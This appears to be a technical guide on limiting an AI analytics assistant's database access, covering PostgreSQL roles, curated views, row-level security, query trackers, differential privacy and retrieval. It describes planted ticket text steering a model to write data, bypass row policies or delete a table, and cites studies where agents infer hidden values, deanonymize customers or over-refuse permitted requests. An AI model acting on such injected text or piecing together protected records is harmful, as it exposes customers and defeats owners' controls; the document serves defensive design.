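The three `GRANT` lines let the role connect to the shop's database, use one schema and read two views, which are prepared selections of columns and rows. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads the underlying tables with its owner's permissions, so the role needs no access to the tables themselves. The role cannot write because it has no other grants. The last two lines only set defaults, which a query could change for its own session.

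If the `UPDATE` gets past the filter and escapes the read-only transaction through a flaw like the one in Anthropic's server, PostgreSQL still rejects it because `analyst_assistant` has only `SELECT` permission on the orders view.

The role can still have more permissions than these lines suggest. It inherits permissions from any role it belongs to, and by default PostgreSQL lets every role run newly created functions. If a developer has written a refund function that runs with its owner's permissions, the analyst's role could use it to update an order without any update permission of its own. A read-only transaction would block the update inside that function, so it is worth using both layers. The shop should also revoke permission to run such functions and test a forbidden write through the assistant's login.

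Many tool servers request far more access than they need. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the database permissions requested in the set-up instructions of 254 public servers with the operations in their code. In 81.5% of cases, the instructions requested a higher level of access than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers explicitly requested administrator rights or all privileges, although the code for 31 of those contained only statements that read data or insert rows. The comparison could not include queries that users configured later, so some of the extra access may have had a purpose.

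Even a well-designed assistant can lose the protection of database permissions if its operator uses the wrong login. In *SQL Query Engine*, Ijaz (2026) relies on a read-only setting in the database driver, the library that connects the program to PostgreSQL, and calls it a hard boundary. However, his example configuration logs in as `postgres`, conventionally the administrator account. If a query escaped the read-only transaction, that account's permissions would probably not stop it.

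Ma and colleagues agree that giving each server its own account with minimal permissions is a strong baseline, but note that several servers often share one account. They therefore built MAP, a check that runs on the same machine as the tool server. MAP identifies the process sending each query and classifies the query as reading, writing or administration, in ascending order. An administrator sets the highest class allowed for each process, and MAP blocks any query above that class.

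In a demonstration, planted text led a reporting server with administrator credentials to delete a table of users, and MAP blocked the same operation. MAP added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. It suits organizations that cannot easily separate their database accounts. It does not replace the finer limits of a database role, because a process with permission to read could still read any table open to its account.

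### Reads that have side effects

A `SELECT` can call functions that do more than return data. PostgreSQL has built-in functions that cancel another query, close another connection or turn a replica into a main server. An ordinary read-only transaction can allow such actions because, according to Google Cloud, they may not need a transaction ID, the number PostgreSQL assigns when a transaction writes data.

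Roles offer some protection, because an ordinary account can close only connections belonging to its own role or to a role it is a member of. But if every employee's questions run through one service account, one employee's query could close another's connection. Google's locked mode blocks these functions, as well as queries that reach into linked databases. It also blocks customer-written functions until an administrator makes exceptions, so some legitimate reports may stop working at first.

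Linked databases need their own permissions, because a query can reach them from the database where the shop has restricted the role. PostgreSQL 19 extends a read-only transaction to linked PostgreSQL databases, but Fujii (2026), in *postgres_fdw*, reported several gaps in this feature. The shop should give the link a read-only login.

Sequence counters are another source of side effects. If the shop numbers its orders from a counter, a `SELECT` that fetches the next number advances the counter, and undoing the transaction does not return the number. This leaves a gap that an accountant may later have to explain. PostgreSQL blocks changes to a permanent counter inside a read-only transaction, and the analyst's role also has no permission to use the shop's counter. The block is strict enough to interfere with maintenance. PostgreSQL's *Allow logical replication workers to ignore default_transaction_read_only*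 fixed a case in which the read-only default stopped the database from copying counters between servers.

Ordinary reads also take locks. While a query runs, PostgreSQL prevents anyone from deleting or restructuring the tables it is reading. This rarely matters, but if a developer tries to add a column to the orders table while the assistant is running a slow query about last month's refunds, the change has to wait, and PostgreSQL makes later queries on that table wait behind it. The checkout page could then hang for customers.

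Database permissions don't restrict web requests. Many websites use a plain page request to confirm an email address or cancel a booking, even though the web's technical standards reserve such requests for retrieving information. If the shop's assistant could open links, it might approve a return by opening one in a ticket. The shop can avoid this by not giving the assistant a general web tool. If the assistant needs data from another service, the shop can restrict it to listed addresses and use a key that the service itself limits to reading.

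Some software also writes when it is supposed only to read. The accounting program GnuCash creates a temporary table every time it opens a database, even in read-only mode, to test for an old bug. GnuCash's *allow SESSION_READ_ONLY open a DBI book without write privileges* (2026) explains that a user with permission only to select data therefore cannot open the accounts. An administrator could grant the missing permission, which is fairly harmless for temporary tables, but it is safer to find out what a program writes first.

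### Limits on costly queries

Even a query with no side effects can overload a production database. If the shop has 200,000 orders and 50,000 tickets, and the model writes a query that joins them without specifying how they match, the database may have to process ten billion combinations. The model may also retry a failed query several times. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers to disclose unusually high resource use in a tool's description, but this does not prevent a bad query from running.

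A timeout stops a query after a fixed period, such as the ten seconds set in the shop's role. A query can change this setting, so the tool server should also time each query and cancel any that runs too long. Timeouts sometimes stop useful work. For example, a comparison of five years of orders may need a minute, and the shop could run it at night under a separate role.

Row caps limit how much data a query returns. Ijaz's system returns at most 50 rows to the user and, by default, shows the model only three when it tries to repair a query. This protects memory and reduces the text the model has to process, but it does little to reduce the database's work, because a query can count all ten billion combinations and still return a single row. Ijaz acknowledges that his system needs a timeout as well as its limit on retries.

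Quotas restrict repeated use. The role above allows two connections at once, and the tool server can limit how many queries each employee runs per hour. In data warehouses that charge by the amount of data a query scans, a daily scanning limit also limits the bill. These limits need to be low enough to stop a model that keeps retrying, but high enough to allow a question that takes half a dozen tool calls.

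### Replicas and snapshots

A read replica, like the one Replit gives its coding agent, runs on a separate server from the original database. It protects the checkout from most of the assistant's heavy queries, because they use the replica's processor and memory. It is also the last barrier against the planted `UPDATE`. Even if an administrator has mistakenly given the analyst's role permission to change orders, a standard PostgreSQL replica rejects the `UPDATE` because it accepts changes only from the main server. According to PostgreSQLCO.NF, the read-only setting is always on in a replica.

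Only someone with the right to promote the replica to a main server can remove the replica's ban on writing. The assistant must also have no other way to reach the main database. The ban is easy to bypass if the tool server's configuration still contains the old address and password, or if the replica links to another system where the assistant's login can write. A full replica also contains the same customer addresses as the original, so using one does not protect confidentiality.

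With a replica, the shop has to pay for, monitor, update and secure a second server. The replica also lags behind the main server, usually by seconds but sometimes by much longer when the main server is busy. The delay doesn't matter for a question about last month's refund complaints, but an employee who asks whether a customer's refund has just gone through might get the wrong answer. The assistant should therefore display the time of the latest data it used.

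Long queries can increase the lag. If the main server has removed old versions of rows that a query on the replica still needs, PostgreSQL must either postpone incoming changes or cancel the query. Administrators can configure the main server to keep the old versions longer, but these take up space in the production database. A replica therefore reduces the effect of slow queries on production but does not eliminate it, so the timeout is still necessary.

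A snapshot is a copy of the database taken at one moment, for example at two o'clock each night. The shop can leave delivery addresses out of the copy and let the analyst run slow queries without affecting the checkout. Unlike a replica, a snapshot may accept writes if the role permits them. A mistaken `UPDATE` would change only the copy, which the next night's version would replace. However, the data can be a day old, and someone has to check that the nightly job succeeded. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, staff must delete it from any snapshots they have kept as well as from the production database.

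## Curated views and approved queries

The analyst's database role can read only two views, so whoever writes those views decides what the assistant can find out about the shop. Each of these curated views is a saved query that the assistant can use like a table. How a view is written affects both whether answers are correct and whether they keep data confidential.

### Building a view

Suppose the shop's orders table contains these rows:

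| order_id | customer_id | region | product | price | refunded | status | ordered_at | courier_note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70412 | 3391 | North | Kettle | 40.00 | 0.00 | delivered | 3 Nov, 10:14 | Key under blue pot |
| 70413 | 1820 | South | Kettle | 40.00 | 0.00 | delivered | 3 Nov, 11:02 | |
| 70414 | 3391 | North | Toaster | 30.00 | 0.00 | cancelled | 4 Nov, 09:40 | Try next door |
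| 70415 | 2207 | North | Lamp | 25.00 | 25.00 | returned | 5 Nov, 16:25 | |

A developer defines the northern view like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW assistant.northern_orders
  WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT o.order_id, k.customer_key, o.product, o.status,
       CASE WHEN o.status = 'cancelled' THEN 0
            ELSE o.price - o.refunded END AS net_sales,
       o.ordered_at::date AS ordered_on
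FROM orders o
JOIN customer_keys k ON k.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.region = 'North';
```

The assistant then sees this:

| order_id | customer_key | product | status | net_sales | ordered_on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70412 | k-58d1 | Kettle | delivered | 40.00 | 3 Nov |
| 70414 | k-58d1 | Toaster | cancelled | 0.00 | 4 Nov |
| 70415 | k-e07a | Lamp | returned | 0.00 | 5 Nov |

The view omits the courier's notes, because they describe people's homes and aren't needed to answer sales questions. It also omits the southern order. A random key replaces the customer number, so the assistant can still tell that one customer placed two orders. A hash of the number (a scrambled version computed by a fixed formula) would be weaker protection, since anyone who knew the formula could run it on every possible customer number and compare the results.

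A view can also mask single values. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* describes a phone list view that leaves a number blank if its owner has marked it private.

The `net_sales` column gives sales a single definition. Without it, the model might use the full price for one employee's question about sales and subtract refunds for another's. The cancelled toaster order stays in the view, with net sales of zero, because people who cancel orders also complain about refunds. If the developer had dropped cancelled orders to simplify the sales figures, the analyst's count of complaints would have been too low, and the analyst could not have told this from the answer.

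A named person should be responsible for these definitions, including approving changes and answering questions when the finance department gets a different total. An ordinary view runs its query each time it is used, so it is as current as the tables it reads. If the shop stores the results instead, to reduce the load on the production database, it also has to set a refresh time and have the assistant state that time in its answers.

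Changes to a view need review because PostgreSQL keeps the existing permissions when someone replaces it. If a developer adds an email column to the view, every role that could already read the view can read the emails immediately. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW*, a column added later to the underlying table does not appear in the view automatically. PostgreSQL also lets roles with the right permissions write through simple views. The join in `northern_orders` prevents this, but a view of a single table would pass an `UPDATE` on to that table if someone had granted more than `SELECT`.

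Tickets are harder to curate because customers put names, phone numbers and addresses in the text, where dropping columns does not remove them. The shop could run a nightly job that labels each ticket with a product and a type of complaint, and give the assistant only the labels. The labels would be enough to answer the analyst's question, but the assistant could no longer find a type of complaint that nobody had thought to label.

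### Row-level security

With five regions, the shop would need five copies of each view, and sooner or later someone would correct the definition of net sales in only four of them. Row-level security avoids this with rules, attached to the table, that decide row by row what a given identity can see. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes how it works:

1. The table's owner switches row-level security on. Until a policy exists, ordinary roles see no rows at all.
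2. The owner writes a policy, which is a condition that is true or false for each row.
3. When a role with permission to read the table runs a query, PostgreSQL checks the policy before it applies the query's own conditions. Only functions that cannot leak information may run earlier.
4. Rows that fail the check are missing from the result, and no error appears.

For the shop, the policy could look up each employee's region:

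```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_region ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (region = (SELECT s.region FROM staff_regions s
                   WHERE s.login = current_user));
```

Here `current_user` is the database login, so the policy can distinguish employees only if each has their own login. With a shared service account, developers often have the application store the employee's name in a session setting, which the policy then compares with each row. A model that writes its own SQL can change that setting, even from within a `SELECT`, so text planted in a ticket could lead the model to bypass the policy.

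Because the missing rows cause no error, the assistant may present northern sales as the whole company's sales. It should state which region its answer covers. Policies can also widen access by accident. By default, PostgreSQL shows a row if any policy allows it. If someone later adds a policy that opens all returned orders to the returns team but forgets to limit it to that team, the analyst could also see southern returns. A row must also pass every policy declared as restrictive.

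These policies do not apply to superusers or to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. They also do not apply to the table's owner, unless the owner sets `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. By default, a tool server that logs in with the account that created the tables can therefore read every region's rows.

Views can cause the same problem less visibly. A PostgreSQL view normally reads its tables with its owner's permissions, so the owner's row policies apply instead of those of the person running the query. Suppose an administrator who owns the orders table replaces the five regional views with one and relies on the table's policy to separate the regions. The policy does not apply to the administrator, so the view returns every region's orders to everyone who queries it.

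The documented remedy is to set `security_invoker` on the view, which makes PostgreSQL use the permissions and policies of whoever runs the query. But that person then needs permission to read the underlying tables, including the customer numbers the view was meant to hide. The shop can avoid this by putting the lookup of the employee's region in the view's `WHERE` clause instead. Inside the view, `current_user` is still the person running the query, but PostgreSQL uses the view owner's permissions to read the tables.

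A view that filters rows also needs the `security_barrier` option used above. Without it, PostgreSQL may run part of the user's query before the view's filter if that looks faster. For example, a query that tries to convert text to a number can fail on a hidden row and print the hidden value in the error message. Many tool servers return these messages to the model so that it can correct its SQL. The option makes the filter run first, which sometimes makes queries considerably slower. Even with the option, the time a query takes can hint at how much data the filter hides.

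### How much of the query the model writes

The shop can choose how freely the model may query the views. The least restrictive option is to let the model write any SQL, so that it can answer any question the available columns and rows support. *Is It Safe?*, by Altinity, a company that sells hosting for the ClickHouse database, demonstrates this with an invented employee who may read only three report tables. The assistant worked out profit margins by product category. When the employee asked for the highest daily revenue in each region, it answered that the tables contained only monthly figures and offered the best month instead.

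A semantic layer narrows this by defining measures and groupings once, in software. The model requests "net sales by product for November", and the software writes the SQL. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server uses a similar but more generic design. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) explains that the server does not let models write SQL, because their output varies and complex queries are the most likely to contain subtle errors. An administrator lists the tables, views and procedures that each role may use. The model fills in fields such as the view, the filter and the grouping, and a query builder turns them into SQL the same way every time.

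This makes the SQL predictable, but the model can still make the wrong request. If the shop exposes both `price` and `net_sales`, the model may add up the wrong one. The model can also answer fewer questions. According to Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server*, the reading tool works on one table or view at a time and cannot join them. The aggregation tool offers counts, sums, averages, minimums and maximums. Someone at the shop would have to build a view or a stored procedure before the model could match tickets with orders or find the median wait for a refund.

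The server's tools for creating, updating and deleting records are on by default, and the introductory example gives anonymous users every permission on a table of customers. To make the server read-only, the shop would have to turn these tools off and restrict the one that runs stored procedures, since a procedure can change data.

Fixed queries leave the model the least freedom. In Google's MCP Toolbox, a developer writes the SQL in advance and the model fills in the blanks. For the analyst's question, with tickets already labelled, the query could be:

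```sql
SELECT product, count(*) AS complaints
FROM assistant.labelled_tickets
WHERE complaint_type = 'refund'
  AND region = $1
  AND opened_on >= $2 AND opened_on < $3
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY complaints DESC
LIMIT 10;
```

The model supplies the two dates, but the region can come from the analyst's login. Google's *Tools* explains that the server can fill a blank from a verified identity token and ignore anything the model provides for it. The database treats each filled blank as a value, so SQL hidden in a date will not run. This protection does not cover what Google calls template parameters, which insert text such as a table name directly into the query. Google recommends restricting those to a list of allowed values.

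The Toolbox also includes ready-made tools that run any SQL, which Google considers safe only with a developer watching. Tianzhou (2026), in *Top 3 Open Source Multi-Database MCP Servers in 2026*, points out that these tools undo the restriction to approved queries and sometimes have no read-only mode, row limit or timeout. He also notes that the Toolbox doesn't mask data, so the shop would still need its views. Tianzhou works for Bytebase, which sells a competing product that does mask data, but Google's documentation supports his point about tools that run any SQL.

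| Design | What the model supplies | A question the shop's assistant could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free SQL over views | The whole query | Which streets had the most failed deliveries? (The views contain no addresses.) |
| Structured requests or a semantic layer | A measure, filters and groupings | What was the median wait for a refund? (Nobody has defined it.) |
| Fixed queries | Values such as dates | Do customers who complain order again? (Nobody has written the query.) |

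If the role and views are set up correctly, free SQL cannot reach any column or row that the shop meant to hide. Fixed queries still reduce the damage from a planted instruction, because the query above can return at most ten products and their counts, while free SQL could list every order in the view. The shop could sensibly use fixed queries for figures that people need repeatedly, such as monthly sales, and keep free SQL for analysts who can check what the model wrote. Questions that the fixed queries do not cover would show which queries to add next.

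### Whether a narrower schema improves answers

Vendors say curation makes answers more accurate as well as safer. Microsoft, for example, writes that good descriptions of tables and columns help models build better queries, but gives no measurements. The best evidence among these sources is less encouraging than the vendors' claims.

In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added invented job roles to three existing tests of turning questions into SQL. Each role had permission to use certain columns. A language model proposed the roles, and each set of roles needed approval from at least three of four human experts. This produced 21,502 combinations of question and role across 53 databases. Each model tested received the role's permissions in its prompt and had to either write a permitted query or refuse. The researchers counted a violation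 if a model used forbidden data or answered a question it should have refused.

| Model | Violations on Spider (simplest) | Violations on BIRD | Violations on LiveSQLBench (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b, specialised in SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a real deployment, the database would block any query that used a forbidden column, so many of these violations would leave a question unanswered rather than leak data. Violations became more frequent as the reference query joined more tables, which is a reason to build common joins into the view.

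Fei and colleagues trained one small open model to respect permissions, using examples with roles. Its violations on Spider fell from about 50% to 5.6%, but it then refused 20.4% of all requests even though the role permitted them.

Fei and colleagues also tested a curated schema by showing models only the columns that the role could use. On BIRD, this reduced violations for four of the five models, but for GPT-5-mini, the strongest, violations rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. With the full schema, it answered about 126 of 1,534 questions using only permitted columns when it should have refused. With the reduced schema, this happened about 266 times. A few of these answers may have been legitimate ways around a missing column, because each case is judged by one reference query. But of the model's roughly 410 violations with the reduced schema, 380 gave the wrong result.

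A database cannot detect this kind of error because the query uses only permitted data. If the analyst asks which product makes the most profit, and the view leaves out what the shop paid for its stock, the model may rank products by net sales and call that profit. The shop could reduce this risk by telling the model which kinds of data exist but are unavailable, as long as their names reveal nothing confidential. This experiment measured violations and did not test the vendors' claim that models answer permitted questions more accurately when they have fewer columns to choose from.

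### Keeping separate businesses apart

Row filters matter even more when one assistant serves competing businesses. PAR Technology provides software to more than 300 restaurant businesses, some with franchise owners who are allowed to see only their own locations' data. The company's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security*, published on the AWS blog in June 2026, gives the example of two people who ask for last week's total sales. The right answer is $84,000 for the owner of two restaurants and $9.2 million for the manager of the whole chain.

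PAR's first version relied solely on the SQL written by the model to control which data a user could see. The company decided that this was unsafe for production because the model might occasionally omit the right filter. In the current system, the application cryptographically signs each request together with the identifiers of the customer organisation, the business and the user, so changing an identifier in transit invalidates the signature. A language model then checks that the question matches a supported measure. If it doesn't, the model asks the user to clarify the question or choose from a list.

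Next, ordinary software writes the first part of the SQL query, which defines temporary tables that contain only the locations the user may see. The model receives the tables' column names and writes the second part, which calculates the answer from the tables. The system combines the two parts and runs them as one query. Even if a user asks for another business's sales, the temporary tables don't contain those rows.

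PAR calls all three layers deterministic, but the check on the question depends on a language model, so it is better understood as an aid to accuracy. The company reports running more than 50,000 queries without exposing one customer's data to another, but it does not describe how it looked for such exposures or whether anyone tried to cause them.

The filter may also have a gap. The finished query has to run under an account that can read the underlying tables, because its first part reads them. If the model's part named one of those tables directly, the temporary tables would not prevent it from reading that table. PAR argues that a model cannot refer to tables it has never seen. But in Fei and colleagues' test with the reduced schema, GPT-5-mini used the names of real hidden columns in 144 of 1,534 questions, and a table name like `store_directory`, from PAR's example, is not hard to guess.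 PAR mentions restricted access controls on the account but does not explain whether they would block such a query.

The database can close this gap by enforcing the filter itself. AWS describes another design in which the data platform applies rules by row, column and cell, whatever the query contains. The shop's design has the same advantage because the analyst's role has no permission on the underlying orders table. If a model guesses the table's name and queries it, the database returns an error.

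## What permitted answers reveal about hidden records

A database that hides individual rows can still reveal their contents through totals. Suppose the shop's marketing team is not allowed to see any individual customer's refunds. The team's assistant cannot query the orders table or the views. Its only tool adds up refunds for any group of customers the model describes, and the tool's code rejects groups of fewer than five.

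A marketing employee asks the tool for total refunds to two groups of customers in a small town. The town's 10 customers received 5,200 euros in total, and the 9 who are not gold members of the shop's loyalty scheme received 4,600 euros. The tool answers both queries because both groups are above the minimum size. The one gold member therefore received 600 euros, and an employee who knows who that member is can link the amount to them.

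Masking and row-level security do not prevent this, because they control what each query may read, and the shop allows both queries. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) observed that access controls have "no notion of a history of information already given out".

### Trackers

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that minimum group sizes almost never protect individual records. They studied a stricter rule than the shop's, in which a query on a database of n records had to cover at least k records and at most n − k. Without the upper limit, someone could work out one person's value by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone.

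They write q(C) for the total over all records that meet condition C. If C describes one person, an attacker splits it into two broader conditions, A and B, which only that person meets together. In the example, A is "lives in the town" and B is "is a gold member". The condition T = "A and not B" is called an individual tracker, an idea they credit to Jan Schlörer, and it gives the forbidden figure by subtraction:

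q(C) = q(A) − q(T), or 600 = 5,200 − 4,600.

An individual tracker works for one person. Denning and colleagues added the general tracker, a single condition T that works for everyone in the database. It only has to match at least 2k records and leave out at least 2k. Any total that the database refuses because the group is too small then follows from four that it allows:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

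The two added groups count the target twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the other two groups removes everyone once, which leaves only the target. With a minimum of five, T needs at least ten customers inside it and ten outside, and "has ordered since June" would probably work. Raising the minimum helps little. General trackers can exist until the minimum exceeds a quarter of the records in the database, and a pair of trackers extends the attack to a third. A minimum that high would make the database refuse most useful questions.

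### Reconstruction from approximate answers

The shop could make its answers slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, worked out how wrong they need to be. Imagine n customers, each with a secret value dᵢ that is 1 if they received a refund and 0 if they did not. An attacker can ask how many customers in any set S received one, and the answer a(S) is off by at most E:

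|a(S) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E, where the sum runs over the customers in S.

If the attacker has an answer for every possible set of customers, each within E of the true count, any list of ones and zeros that fits all the answers differs from the true list in at most 4E places. The customers marked 1 in the true list and 0 in the attacker's form one of these sets. Its true count is its full size, and its count in the attacker's list is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the set has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E customers are marked 0 in the true list and 1 in the attacker's. With 1,000 customers and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

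Nobody can ask about every subset of 1,000 customers, so Dinur and Nissim's other result matters more in practice. If the errors are much smaller than √n, where n is the number of customers, an efficient algorithm can recover nearly the whole list from roughly n log² n random queries. For 10,000 customers, √n is 100, so a database that answers an unlimited number of such queries needs errors of about 100, however few customers each query covers.

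### Partial defences

A minimum group size is still worth having because it has little downside and blocks direct questions about smaller groups. But it works only if the model can't bypass the tool that enforces it. If the assistant's database role could read individual refunds, the model could query a group of one directly.

An overlap check refuses a query if its group shares too many people with an earlier one. The town's two groups share nine customers, so a limit of three would stop the second query. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton calculated that if every group has k members and no two share more than r, an attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r totals to work out one person's value. For groups of five that share at most one person, the minimum is five queries, which a program can easily send. The check also blocks ordinary questions, because an employee who has asked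 for a region's total can no longer ask about a town in it. Two employees can also get around the check by asking one question each and combining the answers, unless the shop checks their queries together.

A cap on the number of queries is even less effective against trackers. The attack on the town took two queries, and a general tracker needs at most six. A cap is more useful against the reconstruction attack, which needs thousands.

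Rounding to the nearest 500 euros turns the town's totals into 5,000 and 4,500, so the employee knows only that the gold member received between 0 and 1,000 euros. But the employee can add the same person to other groups, for example by asking about "customers in the next town, or gold members in this one", and then subtract each group's own total. Each difference is 500 or 1,000. If the groups' totals are spread evenly between the rounding points, about four in five differences are 500, and the average is 600. Dorothy Denning proposed computing averages from a random sample of each group instead, so that the questioner cannot control exactly whose records count.

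For routine reports, it is better to fix the groups in advance. Denning and colleagues note that if the shop divides its customers into blocks and every answer covers whole blocks, clever queries can at best isolate a block. The shop could make the town one block and offer no split by membership. But their analysis assumes that nobody changes the data during the attack. On a live database, the employee can ask for the town's total on Monday and again on Tuesday. If one customer received a refund in between, the difference is that refund. To prevent this, the shop would have to wait until at least five customers in a block had received refunds before releasing new figures for that block.

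### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the probability of any answer. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible answers:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, any answer is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the gold member's real data as with different data. If someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the gold member had received a refund, one answer could make them at most 73% sure either way.

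For totals, the usual method is to add random noise. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, the journal version of a 2006 paper) matches the noise to the query's sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the true answer. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale, which equals the average size of the error, is the sensitivity divided by ε.

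Suppose the shop counts at most 1,000 euros of refunds per customer. One customer can then change a total by no more than 1,000 euros, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 1,000 euros. The town's total will be off by 1,000 euros on average, and by more than 3,000 euros one time in 20. If the employee subtracts one noisy total from the other, the result is 600 euros plus an error with a standard deviation of 2,000 euros, so the employee learns almost nothing about the gold member. The noise also makes the town's total of little use for legitimate purposes. But if refunds across the country total 5.2 million euros, the same noise changes the figure by about 0.02% on average.

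Each answer uses up some privacy. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) explains that the ε values of successive queries add up, and that a privacy budget is the largest sum the database allows. To fit both town queries into a budget of 1, the shop could give each an ε of 0.5, which doubles the noise. Once the budget is used up, the tool can only repeat old answers or refuse.

The tool has to repeat old answers anyway. If it drew fresh noise each time, an assistant could ask the same question 100 times and average the results, which would cut the typical error from 1,000 euros to about 110. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker with 16 queries estimated a hidden value four to five times more accurately when the system added fresh noise to each answer than when it added noise once and reused the result.

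Reuse also makes the budget last longer. *ReBound* (2026) simulated two analyst sessions of ten queries each on New York taxi data. With a fixed budget and no reuse, the system answered four queries in one session and three in the other. With reuse, it answered all ten in both.

The shop also has to store the running total permanently. *DPSQL+* (2026) describes an SQL library that combines differential privacy with a minimum group size. The library tracks the budget only while the program is running, so if the shop restarted the program every night, employees would get a new budget every morning. It also rejects nested subqueries and any query that does not aggregate data, so the model could run fewer kinds of query.

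NIST considers differential privacy relatively mature but short of standards. The US Census Bureau is among its users. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organisations judge vendors' promises. A shop buying such a product should at least ask for the value of ε, the cap on each person's contribution and the period the privacy budget covers.

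### When an assistant writes the queries

In 1979 these attacks required someone who understood them and was patient enough to type the queries. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. An attacker who knew ten such facts about a patient could find an individual tracker, if one existed, in at most 1,024 queries. An assistant with no query limit could send that many in minutes.

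An assistant can also make the deduction when nobody wants it to. If the marketing employee asks why the town's refunds are so high, the model may break the total down by membership, subtract, and answer that a single gold member accounts for 600 euros. The employee sees only that answer and can't tell from it that the tool would have refused a query about that group.

Researchers have published few experiments on this kind of inference by agents. The closest to the shop's case is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*. In one version of the attack, a user asked a series of permitted questions and combined the answers. In the other, the user stated a goal and left the agent to plan the queries. They ran 25 attacks of each kind against each system, including one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with four different models:

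| System | Success when the user planned the queries | Success when the agent planned them |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| Google's BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |

With 25 attacks, a single success is 4%, so the small differences mean little. Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even if the attacker did not recover an exact value. Some attacks may have succeeded because the agent's database account had too many permissions. Newer models may do better or worse.

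A model could also act as a guard that checks each question against the conversation so far. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SAFENLIDB* with written privacy rules and simulated conversations. GPT-4o recognised 92% of attacks that used complementary queries but only 50% of those that inferred a secret from aggregates. A much smaller model they trained for the job recognised 80% of the aggregate attacks but misjudged more of the harmless conversations.

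Dividing the data among several assistants does not stop a questioner from combining permitted answers to infer hidden records. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave each of several agents one harmless table, such as customers' names or their purchases of medical products. An attacking agent received a correct plan for combining the tables, so the results are close to a worst case. Two of the three models tested as defenders blocked only 31–39% of sensitive queries when they reasoned about each request. Prompting the defenders to consider what the questioner might be trying to infer raised blocking to 89–97%, but success on legitimate tasks fell to 53–62%. Letting the agents share their query histories and giving each one a veto was a better compromise, blocking 86–90% of sensitive queries while still completing 66–70% of legitimate tasks.

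Ordinary software can keep count more reliably than a model can. In *PlanTwin* (2026), a local program weights each field by how much it helps identify someone. It adds up what it has released about each object during a conversation and blocks anything that would exceed a limit. This is a practical rule with no mathematical guarantee. The shop would need to keep such a count for each employee across all conversations, because otherwise an employee could reset it by opening a new chat.

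Inference can also reveal who is behind the random customer keys in the shop's northern view. The view shows that customer `k-58d1` ordered a kettle on 3 November and a toaster the next day. If a customer mentions both orders in a signed review, anyone with access to the view can find the rest of that person's orders. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents an anonymised table and a second table with one person in common, then asked an ordinary business question that did not ask for records to be linked. Claude 4.5 linked the person's records in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%, depending on the type of data. A privacy instruction in the system prompt cut Claude's average linking rate from 77% to 7% and its success on the business task from 97% to 92%. The tables had only ten rows each, so a real customer list would be harder to match.

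Text can be matched in the same way. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works. If the shop's assistant could search the web, deleting names from support tickets would not be enough to keep customers anonymous.

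## Searching approved documents under access rules

Much of what the shop's employees need to know is in documents such as the returns policy, supplier contracts, the staff handbook and meeting minutes. An assistant usually finds the relevant ones through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and adds the best matches to the model's input. The software searches an index containing copies of the text, and a contract's original permissions protect its copy only if someone also applies them to the index.

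### From document to answer

Suppose the analyst asks how long customers have to return a faulty kettle. Most systems go through five steps, and an access rule can get lost at each of them:

1. **Splitting.** Software cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A passage from a supplier contract has no list of readers unless the software copies the contract's list to it.
2. **Embedding.** A second model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. The numbers do not record who may read the passage.
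3. **Indexing.** A vector database stores the embeddings and links each one to its near neighbours, so that a search can move from passage to passage instead of checking them all. The indexing program often reads the documents through a service account, which can open files that most employees cannot.
4. **Searching.** The system embeds the question too, and the database returns the closest passages. Without a filter, it returns them to anyone who asks.
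5. **Passing text to the model.** The application adds the passages to the model's input. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, points out that redacting the answer afterwards cannot undo this exposure.
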